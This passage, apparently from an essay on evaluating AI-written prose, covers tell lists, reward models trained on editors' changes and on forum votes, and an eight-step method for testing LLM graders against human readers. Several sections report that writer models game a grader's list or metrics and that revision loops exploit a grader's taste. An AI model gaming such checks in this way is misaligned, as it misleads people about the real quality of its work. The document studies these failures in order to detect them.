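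Some independent evidence supports asking critics about one fault at a time. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three model graders with expert annotators on 100 samples. When the experts judged that a text failed a rubric item, the graders agreed 89% to 98% of the time. The best grader agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time on which of two texts was better overall. But the graders were stricter than the experts, and a grader that fails nearly everything will agree with nearly every failure the experts find. Similar strictness may lead Kirchner's critics to keep finding faults.

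Strict critics can also stall a loop. *Autoresearch for Marketplace Catalogs* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly edits a prompt and keeps the edits that score well with a panel of critics. An early version let one critic veto any edit. The loop stalled wherever that critic kept rejecting edits that the others rated highly, so the developers replaced the veto with a limited penalty.

### How a writer model gets round the list

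If the list of tells includes "Here's the puzzle", the writer model can open with "Consider the mystery" instead. This lowers the count by one but gives the reader the same kind of opening. Kirchner acknowledges that a writer model can game his list, and he warns that someone who only removes the tells forces readers to learn new ones.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured this effect with characters' names, which are easy to count. Chat models reuse a few names, such as Elara and Elias, far more often than human authors do. The researchers had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name. If N is the number of characters and c is the number who have a particular name:

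chance of a shared name = the sum over all names of c × (c − 1), divided by N × (N − 1)

If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 12/90, or about 13%. If a ban on "Elara" makes the model call all four of them Mira, the chance is still about 13%, but a program that only looks for "Elara" would report complete success.

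Banning fixed lists of names led the models to repeat other names instead. The models also began inventing names, which more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries.

A different method worked much better. The model wrote each story with placeholders for names, then proposed five sets of names. A program favoured sets whose names had been rare in the model's earlier stories and in the current batch. The average chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of that improvement came from writing the story first and then proposing several sets of names, and the program's preference for rare names added the rest. No readers compared the stories, so the study doesn't show whether they would prefer the result.

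*MUSE* (2026), a story-writing system, had similar trouble with pronouns. Suppressing a group of stylistic patterns in one text left "it" frequent and made "they" more common. A later revision, with an added check for substitutions, reduced "it" and removed the extra "they". *MUSE* also changed its program to count only the dashes in narration, because most dashes in the novels used for comparison occur in dialogue (65% in *Stoner* and 57% in *Jane Eyre*).

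Another precaution is to rebuild the list regularly. *Antislop* (2025) describes how to do this automatically by comparing a model's text with human text and listing whatever the model overuses. A sampler then backs up and tries again whenever the model starts to produce a listed phrase. The developers found almost no loss of quality, but they measured quality with a rubric instead of asking readers.

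A list of reasoning faults can be gamed in the same way. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures six such faults in machine-written scientific papers. One measure is the share of sentences that copy at least half of their wording from an earlier section. An editor can lower that score by rewording the repeated sentences instead of cutting them. When the researchers told a model about the six faults and asked it to revise the papers, the scores fell but the reasoning didn't improve.

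They got better results by checking each edit against the original manuscript and the experiment records, and keeping only the edits that these supported. The remaining gap between machine and human papers was 63% smaller than with the best other revision method. That figure is based on the six measures themselves, and no reader compared the revised papers. Still, the idea suits Kirchner's pipeline, where edits could have been checked against the bullet points.

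### Learning from editors

When people train a reward model by choosing between two drafts, both drafts may be bad, and the choice doesn't show what is wrong with either. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had professional writers edit machine drafts instead. The edited and unedited versions differ only where the writer saw a problem, and the edited one counts as the better text.

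LAMP ("Language model Authored, Manually Polished") is a collection of paragraphs written by language models and edited by professionally trained writers. To create it, researchers turned paragraphs from sources such as *The New Yorker* into 1,057 writing instructions and divided them among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Eighteen writers with training in creative writing then made 8,035 edits to the models' paragraphs and sorted the edits into seven kinds of fault. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. All three models had these faults in similar proportions.

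The researchers also gave the models some of the edits as examples and had them find and rewrite faults themselves. Like Kirchner's panel, this method looks for specific kinds of fault and changes only the passages that have them. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each paragraph without knowing how they differed, and none of them saw a paragraph they had edited. Across 600 rankings, the writer-edited version ranked best, with an average rank of 1.50, followed by the model-edited version at 1.99 and the unedited version at 2.51. This is much stronger evidence for fault-by-fault editing than one author's blind test.

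In half of these comparisons, a professional writer had marked the faults for the model. The model's edits had an average rank of 1.99 with or without that help, so the difficulty was in fixing the faults rather than finding them.

The models were best at simplifying ornate phrases. One of them changed "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" to "he remained confused". They did badly when a passage lacked detail, and often added more ornament. Given a character who embodied a city's frustrations, a model added "his eyes a deep well of anger and desperation". A human editor could supply a fact instead, and one replaced a vague line about "unsaid words" with what the character hadn't said, that her boyfriend was black. Kirchner's prose may also have come out flat because it is easier to remove a bad phrase than to work out what should replace it.

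### The Writing Quality Reward Model

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a grader on LAMP, which had grown to 1,282 paragraphs. They trained this grader, the Writing Quality Reward Model, to tell the edited version from the unedited one and to predict the score from 1 to 10 the writer had given each. They tested it on 4,729 judgements from five collections. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each grader agreed with people, for three of the collections and for the average of all five.

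| Grader | Human and machine texts | Versions of one paragraph (LAMP) | Chat answers judged by the public | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Quality Reward Model | 99.8 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Pangram (a detector of AI text) | 100.0 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork (a general reward model) | 90.3 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
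| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

GPT-4o scored 7.5% on pairs of human and machine texts, close to the 5% that Kirchner measured. These pairs inflate the trained model's average, because a grader can get them right just by recognising machine text, as Pangram does. Without them, the trained model averages 67.9%, o3 63.5% and GPT-4o 49.3%.

The LAMP column is the closest to the task of choosing between drafts. The trained model did much better there than the detector and the untrained graders, but it had the advantage of having trained on other paragraphs from the same collection. It did no better than chance at predicting which chat answers the public preferred.

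The researchers then tested the reward model on finished text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on the writers' edits, produced 20 edited versions of each draft. The reward model scored the drafts and the edits, and the researchers discarded any edit that scored below its first draft. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, the highest-scoring edit and a random edit from those that remained, with three writers judging each set.

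The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58 (lower is better), compared with 2.09 for a random survivor and 2.26 for the first draft. So about three quarters of the improvement came from best-of-N selection, which chose the top survivor, and the rest came from editing and discarding the low scorers.

The model's scores also predicted writers' preferences better when the gap between them was larger. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Someone using this model could therefore ignore small differences in score and read those drafts themselves.

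Models wrote all the texts in this test, so it doesn't show that the chosen edits were as good as human writing. The researchers say the edits were far below expert quality.

### Learning from readers' votes

Forum votes are a free alternative to expensive professional editing as a source of reader preferences. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) paired WritingPrompts stories that answered the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later, and so had less time to gather votes. The more popular story was also longer in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner, which left 43,827 pairs for training.

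On 2,480 newer pairs, the best trained reward models agreed with the votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained grader, agreed 73% of the time, and several other large models about 70%. Careful filtering of the pairs mattered more than their number. In a test with a small model and much larger sets of pairs, agreement levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times and at 70% without balancing lengths. Without balanced lengths, the model also strongly preferred the longer story.

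Votes measure popularity on one forum, which depends only partly on prose. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay, while many of the losers were dry or confusing. They also note that votes can depend on when a story appeared and on its author's reputation.

In a test on finished text, readers only slightly preferred the stories that a trained reward model ranked highest. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people from a group of 46 paid online participants compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked one. They preferred the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance, even though these two stories should have been as far apart in quality as any in the set.

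One possible reason is that the reward model was trained on human stories, which vary much more than 64 attempts by similar models. *StoryAlign* reports a related weakness in its trained reward models, which did worse on pairs of machine-written stories, perhaps because it is hard to pick the best of several good, similar stories.

LitBench's reward model, which had learned from forum votes, also couldn't predict professional writers' preferences in the LAMP test, agreeing with them only 47.8% of the time. A grader that had learned from professional writers couldn't predict the public's choices between chat answers either. The 56.4% isn't directly comparable with the Writing Quality Reward Model's results because the two tests had different readers, and experts and lay readers can prefer opposite texts, as they did in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*.

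The two studies that trained story graders to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict got opposite results. In LitBench, explaining first lowered agreement from 78% to 72%. In *Rewarding Creativity*, a trained grader that reasoned first agreed with experts 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for one that only gave a score.

### A good text beside the draft

A grader can also compare a draft with a good text on the same subject. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derived its writing tasks from professional texts, so each task came with a reference text. 36 people with backgrounds in writing rated models' attempts at 200 of these tasks. The researchers measured how often GPT-5.2 agreed with these raters about which of two attempts was better, then repeated the test with one part of the model's instructions removed.

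| What the grader had | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Editing a draft | Writing from an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No list of traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| No reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Giving the grader a reference made the largest difference on every task. When models wrote from an instruction alone, agreement without a reference was barely above chance, even though the grader had a rubric.

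This measures agreement only. Nobody gave readers texts that a grader had chosen in this way. Most writers also don't have a professional version of the text they are trying to write. (Meta's learned rubrics are one way round this, because they turn expert texts into criteria for new ones.)

A grader that sees the original paragraph might notice when a rewrite makes a claim bolder. But if it treats the original as the ideal, it may mark down every change, including the good ones. *RAVEL* doesn't test grading a rewrite against the original, because its references are finished professional texts or, in about a tenth of cases, a model's text that people preferred to the professional one.

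Reference texts can also teach the writer model directly. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a model built a library of writing skills by reconstructing passages from novels, then wrote scripts for short dramas. Five readers compared scripts written with and without the library, and preferred those written with it in 49 of 75 blind judgements. Two of the five had co-written the paper. One reader, a professional screenwriter, preferred the model's script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

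### Comments without shared revisions

*LLM Review* changes what the writer models see, rather than changing the grader's criteria. Three copies of a model with different personas each write a science-fiction story of about 300 words. Each copy comments on the others' drafts, then uses the comments it received to revise its own draft without seeing the others' revisions. The researchers reasoned that writers who keep reading one another's drafts write increasingly similar stories, much as people brainstorming in a group often settle on similar ideas.

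GPT-4o graded the results from 0 to 5 on five qualities. Stories by a small Llama model averaged 4.00 with this method, 3.84 when the copies read and discussed one another's drafts, and 3.54 when a single copy wrote alone. The stories also differed more from a collection of classic science fiction, though the researchers note that randomness, as well as originality, can produce such differences.

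No reader compared the methods. The human ratings that agreed with GPT-4o's came from nine students, who saw only stories produced with the full method, so the ratings can't show that hiding the revisions made the stories better. The method improved on open discussion by 0.16 points on a model grader's scale, and it uses about nine times as much computation as a single draft.

### What each design costs in human labour

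The table compares the designs by whether readers judged the finished text and by how much human work went into building them.

| Design | Did readers compare finished texts? | Human labour to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Tells and narrow critics (*On Slop*) | Yes: one reader, 40 paragraphs | Writing the list and the rubrics |
| Fault-by-fault editing (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Yes: 12 writers, 600 rankings | Example edits by professional writers |
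| Reward model from edits (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Yes: 9 writers, 300 rankings | At least 130 hours of professional editing |
| Reward model from votes (Fein and colleagues) | Yes: 46 people, 40 pairs | No paid labelling |
| Reference beside the draft (*RAVEL*) | No, agreement only | A good text for every task |
| Comments without shared revisions (*LLM Review*) | No, readers rated one method | Almost none |

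The 130 hours are an estimate, based on the writers taking about three hours to edit each batch of 25 LAMP paragraphs. They were paid $100 per batch, so editing the first 1,057 paragraphs would have cost about $4,200. The blind ranking of the finished text cost about $3,000 more. A company could easily afford the total, but it would be expensive for one writer. The researchers have released both the data and the models.

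However, the Writing Quality Reward Model learned from the faults of three models from 2024, and the researchers tested its choices on drafts by two of them. A newer model may have different habits, which the reward model could miss, just as an old list of telltale signs would.

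## How can you test a grader before relying on it?

A grader that did well in a published test may do badly on a different kind of text or on text written by a newer model. A useful test is to compare its judgments on texts like your own with those of the people who will read the finished work.

### Step 1: Find out what readers prefer

To test a grader, you can collect pairs of texts of the kind it will judge, such as two drafts of the same paragraph. You then show each pair to some of the intended readers, without saying where either text came from, and record which one they prefer. Their choices are the correct answers to check the grader's choices against. Other readers are a poor substitute because experts and the general public sometimes prefer opposite texts.

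Each pair needs several readers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. A pair that splits readers evenly has no right answer, so the answer key should contain only pairs with a clear majority. The tester should also record how many pairs this removes, because the remaining ones are easier than the drafts the grader will later judge.

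The test needs some examples that pair a good plain text with a polished but weaker one. A grader that favors polish will get these wrong, and a random set of drafts may contain few of them.

Adjusting the grader's prompt requires a separate set of pairs, because a prompt tuned on the test pairs may fit only those pairs and make the result look better than it should. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives this rule for small tests.

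### Step 2: Keep the original among the candidates

Kirchner's grader chose among five rewrites without seeing the original paragraph. A test should include the original as a candidate and compare how often the grader and the readers choose it. If readers prefer the original in 12 of 30 sets and the grader picks it in one, the grader will regularly replace good text with worse text. It also helps to let the grader declare a tie, and to keep the original whenever it does.

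### Step 3: Add altered copies

To find out what the grader responds to, make copies of a text that each change one thing:

- a padded copy, with extra words and no extra content
- a truncated copy, with necessary material missing
- an ornate copy, with the same claims in fancier language
- a faulty copy, with one false or contradictory statement in an otherwise fluent text

Using the padded and truncated copies together prevents a grader from passing just by choosing the shorter text. Published results on both kinds of copy vary too much between models to predict what an untested grader will do. In the faulty copy, a subtle error is more useful than a glaring one, such as changing "weakens" to "disappears", which is the kind of error that got into Kirchner's winning paragraph.

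A model asked to add ornament may also change a claim, so it's best to read every altered copy yourself. Readers should judge the padded and ornate copies too, in case they like those versions.

Nik Khah and Bahreini used their scrambled stories as a cruder check before they examined any grader's preferences. A grader passed if it chose the real story in at least 80% of 60 pairs and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 50%. The second condition matters in small tests. If a grader gets 8 of 10 pairs right, it meets the 80% threshold, but the interval starts at about 49%, so chance could still explain the result. They fixed the rule before running the check so that they couldn't lower the threshold for a grader they hoped to use.

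### Step 4: Swap the order and remove the labels

You can test a grader by running every pair in both orders and recording how often the verdict changes. Just counting every changed verdict as a tie isn't enough. When Soumik tried that rule on pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other had superficial attractions, it lowered the accuracy of all five graders by 1.5 to 11 percentage points, because it threw away some correct verdicts. The rule is safer when the grader is choosing between a rewrite and the original, since a tie keeps the original.

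The next step is to remove author names, model names and file names. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested what happens when only the file name changes. Popov used four of his own unpublished texts, which he picked because they weren't very good and so left room for scores to move. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored each text's writing from 0 to 10, 152 times under each of six file names, such as "Document", "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Claude".

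When a text carried an AI model's name instead of a neutral name or "Sergey", GPT scored it 0.09 points lower on average and Gemini 0.20 points lower, while Claude scored it 0.12 points higher. The effects on single texts were much larger. Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when it carried Claude's name than when it carried a rival's, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. The largest change a name made to any of Claude's average scores was 0.85 points, or 44% of the gap between its highest-rated and lowest-rated texts. Because the effect changes direction from text to text, subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it.

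Popov repeated the test on 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. This time all three graders scored texts with an AI name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts with a human name. Removing labels doesn't remove self-preference, because under a neutral name GPT still scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini scored its own 0.55 points higher. Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower.

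The file names reached the graders as a line in the prompt, and a name's effect may depend on how it is delivered. In a small follow-up, labelling the exam answer as Claude's raised Claude's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the name was in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the text arrived as an uploaded file. The test should therefore deliver texts exactly as you will later. Each text should also have a meaningless code for a name, since a name like "final_revised" may affect the score too.

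### Step 5: Score the close pairs separately

Suppose 90 of 100 test pairs contain an obviously broken draft, and the other ten compare a good but plain text with a weak but polished one. A grader that gets the 90 right and the ten wrong agrees with readers 90% of the time. But if the writer model rarely produces broken drafts, nearly every choice the grader makes in actual use will resemble the ten it got wrong.

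Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found this pattern with grammar. They used 348 pairs of English sentences from a published test, whose answer key marks one sentence in each pair as acceptable and the other as unacceptable. About 20 people had judged each pair, and in 19 pairs no more than half of them agreed with the key. Three recent models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the 19 disputed pairs, while a single person caught 47%. The models nearly always chose the key's answer, which was usually right. On a larger French test the gap was smaller, with the models catching 38% to 46% of disputed pairs and one person 50%.

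The same study shows the risk of letting a model decide which test pairs to remove. When Tang and Qu deleted the pairs that one grader had flagged as doubtful, the average accuracy of ten other models rose by 5.6 points. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did not change it. The grader had flagged many sound pairs that were difficult for models but not for people.

Correlations can mislead in a similar way. In Landesberg's study of chat answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The first figure is higher because some prompts mostly got good answers and others mostly got bad ones, and GPT-5's scores reflected that difference. Telling prompts apart doesn't help a grader choose among drafts of one paragraph. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests discarding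 or improving a grader if its squared correlation with people is below 0.2. That guideline is meant for estimating averages, but it shows how much it matters which correlation is used. The correlation across all prompts passes, at 0.22 when squared, while the one for answers to the same prompt fails, at 0.07.

The test also has to ask the question that the grader will answer in use, because a grader may agree with people on one question and not on another. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five graders' agreement with people on the quality of answers was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), which used mostly contested cases, graders and people agreed on 54 of 55 comparisons of particular attributes, but on which response was better overall in only 13 of 22 cases. A grader can evidently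 describe two drafts much as readers would and still weigh their merits differently.

### What RAND's essay test can and can't tell a writer

Dev and colleagues at RAND compared five ways of setting up a grader. They tried four of them on 235 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, which experts had scored from 1 to 6. The table gives the graders' average error as a percentage of the scale.

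| Grader | One rubric, one prompt | Rubric rewritten by a model | Rubric split into weighted criteria | Automatically tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 13.7 |

The plain rubric did as well as anything more elaborate. Three administrative assistants, who each graded 47 of the essays, had an average error of 15.9%. The automatic tuning used essays that one model had written and another had scored. Dev and colleagues suspect that the resulting prompts fitted those essays too closely, which is a good reason to tune a grader on real texts. The poor results for split criteria aren't evidence against Kirchner's narrow critics, because those critics don't produce an overall score.

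An error of 12% is roughly two thirds of a point on the six-point scale. A grader with that error can tell a strong student from a weak one, but two drafts of the same paragraph may differ by less than that. None of the essays were machine rewrites, so the test couldn't show whether the grader prefers machine prose.

### Step 6: Use enough pairs

If readers choose one side in a share p of n pairs, the approximate 95% interval for their true preference is:

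p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

In a blind test of 40 paragraphs, Kirchner chose between his pipeline's version and the human text at "chance level". If he chose each side 20 times, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%, so he could have had a real preference of 60% for either side. With 40 pairs, one side must win at least 27 times for the result to be statistically significant, and a version he truly prefers 60% of the time would win that often in only about one test in five.

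The table shows roughly how many pairs a test needs to have a good chance of detecting a preference.

| Readers' true preference | Pairs for an 80% chance | Pairs for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 80% | 20 | 25 |

At a minute per pair, one reader can judge 194 pairs in a little over three hours. Comparing two graders, or two prompts for the same grader, requires more pairs. With 400 pairs, Soumik could reliably detect only differences of at least 4 to 5 points.

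Extra votes on the same pairs add less information than votes on new pairs. Five readers who each judge 40 pairs produce 200 votes, but if their votes on a given pair correlate at 0.2, those votes carry about as much information as 111 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that treating several graders' votes on one pair as independent can change a study's conclusion.

The answer key can also correct a grader's average. Suppose that the grader prefers the revised text in 70% of new pairs. In the answer key, it chose the revised text in 90% of the pairs where readers did, and in 50% of the pairs where readers preferred the original. The estimate of what readers would prefer is then:

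(0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.50

The apparent 70% success rate was really 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that a human-labelled set is essential because it makes this kind of correction possible. The correction applies only to the average, so it can't identify which revisions to keep.

### Step 7: Decide what the grader may do

The results below are invented. Each grader judged 500 pairs, 100 of them close, and 100 items for every other row. In this example, readers preferred the originals to the padded and ornate copies.

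| Result | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with readers, all pairs | 86% | 88% | 61% |
| Agrees with readers, close pairs | 74% | 52% | 50% |
| Prefers original to padded copy | 90% | 45% | 40% |
| Prefers original to ornate copy | 85% | 20% | 35% |
| Prefers original to truncated copy | 95% | 96% | 66% |
| Same text wins in both orders | 93% | 90% | 58% |
| Rejects a faulty text shown alone | 84% | 80% | 40% |
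| Rejects a sound text shown alone | 8% | 10% | 35% |
| Justified use | Choosing | Vetoing only | None |

Grader B has the highest overall agreement, but it does no better than chance on close pairs and usually picks the ornate copy, so it shouldn't choose between drafts. However, it rejects faulty texts eight times as often as sound ones, so it can discard drafts if something else screens out the ornate ones.

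Grader C rejects sound texts almost as often as faulty ones, and its choice between two texts often depends on which comes first, so neither its rejections nor its choices are useful.

Grader A can choose between drafts, though it will still get perhaps one in four close pairs wrong. The interval around its 74% runs from about 65% to 82%, so it is clearly better than guessing on these pairs. For an important paragraph, it makes sense to let Grader A narrow the drafts to two and have a person decide.

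### Step 8: Keep watching once the loop starts

A grader can pass all of these tests and still fail later, because a revision loop or training run produces texts unlike the ones in the tests. A second grader and a small group of readers can catch this failure if their judgments are kept out of the loop.

The second grader should come from another company. It should also score each version in a new conversation, because Pan and colleagues' grader stayed closer to human raters when it couldn't see the earlier drafts. Agreement between the two graders is only weak reassurance. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove shared errors. Disagreement is more informative because it suggests that the loop has begun to exploit something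 only the first grader rewards.

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, showed that outside graders can help people decide when to stop revising. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for rice farmers and revised it ten times, then 12 crop scientists and 14 model graders scored all 11 versions. The scientists' scores peaked after three or four revisions, about a third above the first version's score, and eventually fell below it. The model graders scored everything too high but mostly ranked the versions in an order similar to the scientists', with correlations of 0.58 to 0.90. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that graders screened against experts can identify the best version, though they studied only one series of revisions.

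Readers are still needed, because the second grader may share the first one's taste. Every few rounds, readers can compare the current version of some randomly chosen texts with the original and with the version from the previous check, without knowing which is which. Kim (2026) shows in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that a study can make better use of human ratings by collecting more of them where the grader predicts them poorly. For a writer, this probably means collecting more ratings on pairs whose versions are close in quality.

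The loop should stop when its score keeps rising but the readers' preference or the second grader's score falls, and the writer should go back to the last version that readers liked. With only 20 or 30 pairs per check, some of these falls will be due to chance. A false alarm does little harm, since the writer keeps a version that has already done well, whereas missing a real decline lets the text get worse. The final version should be tested on texts that played no part in these decisions, and the whole test should be repeated when the grader or the writer model changes.
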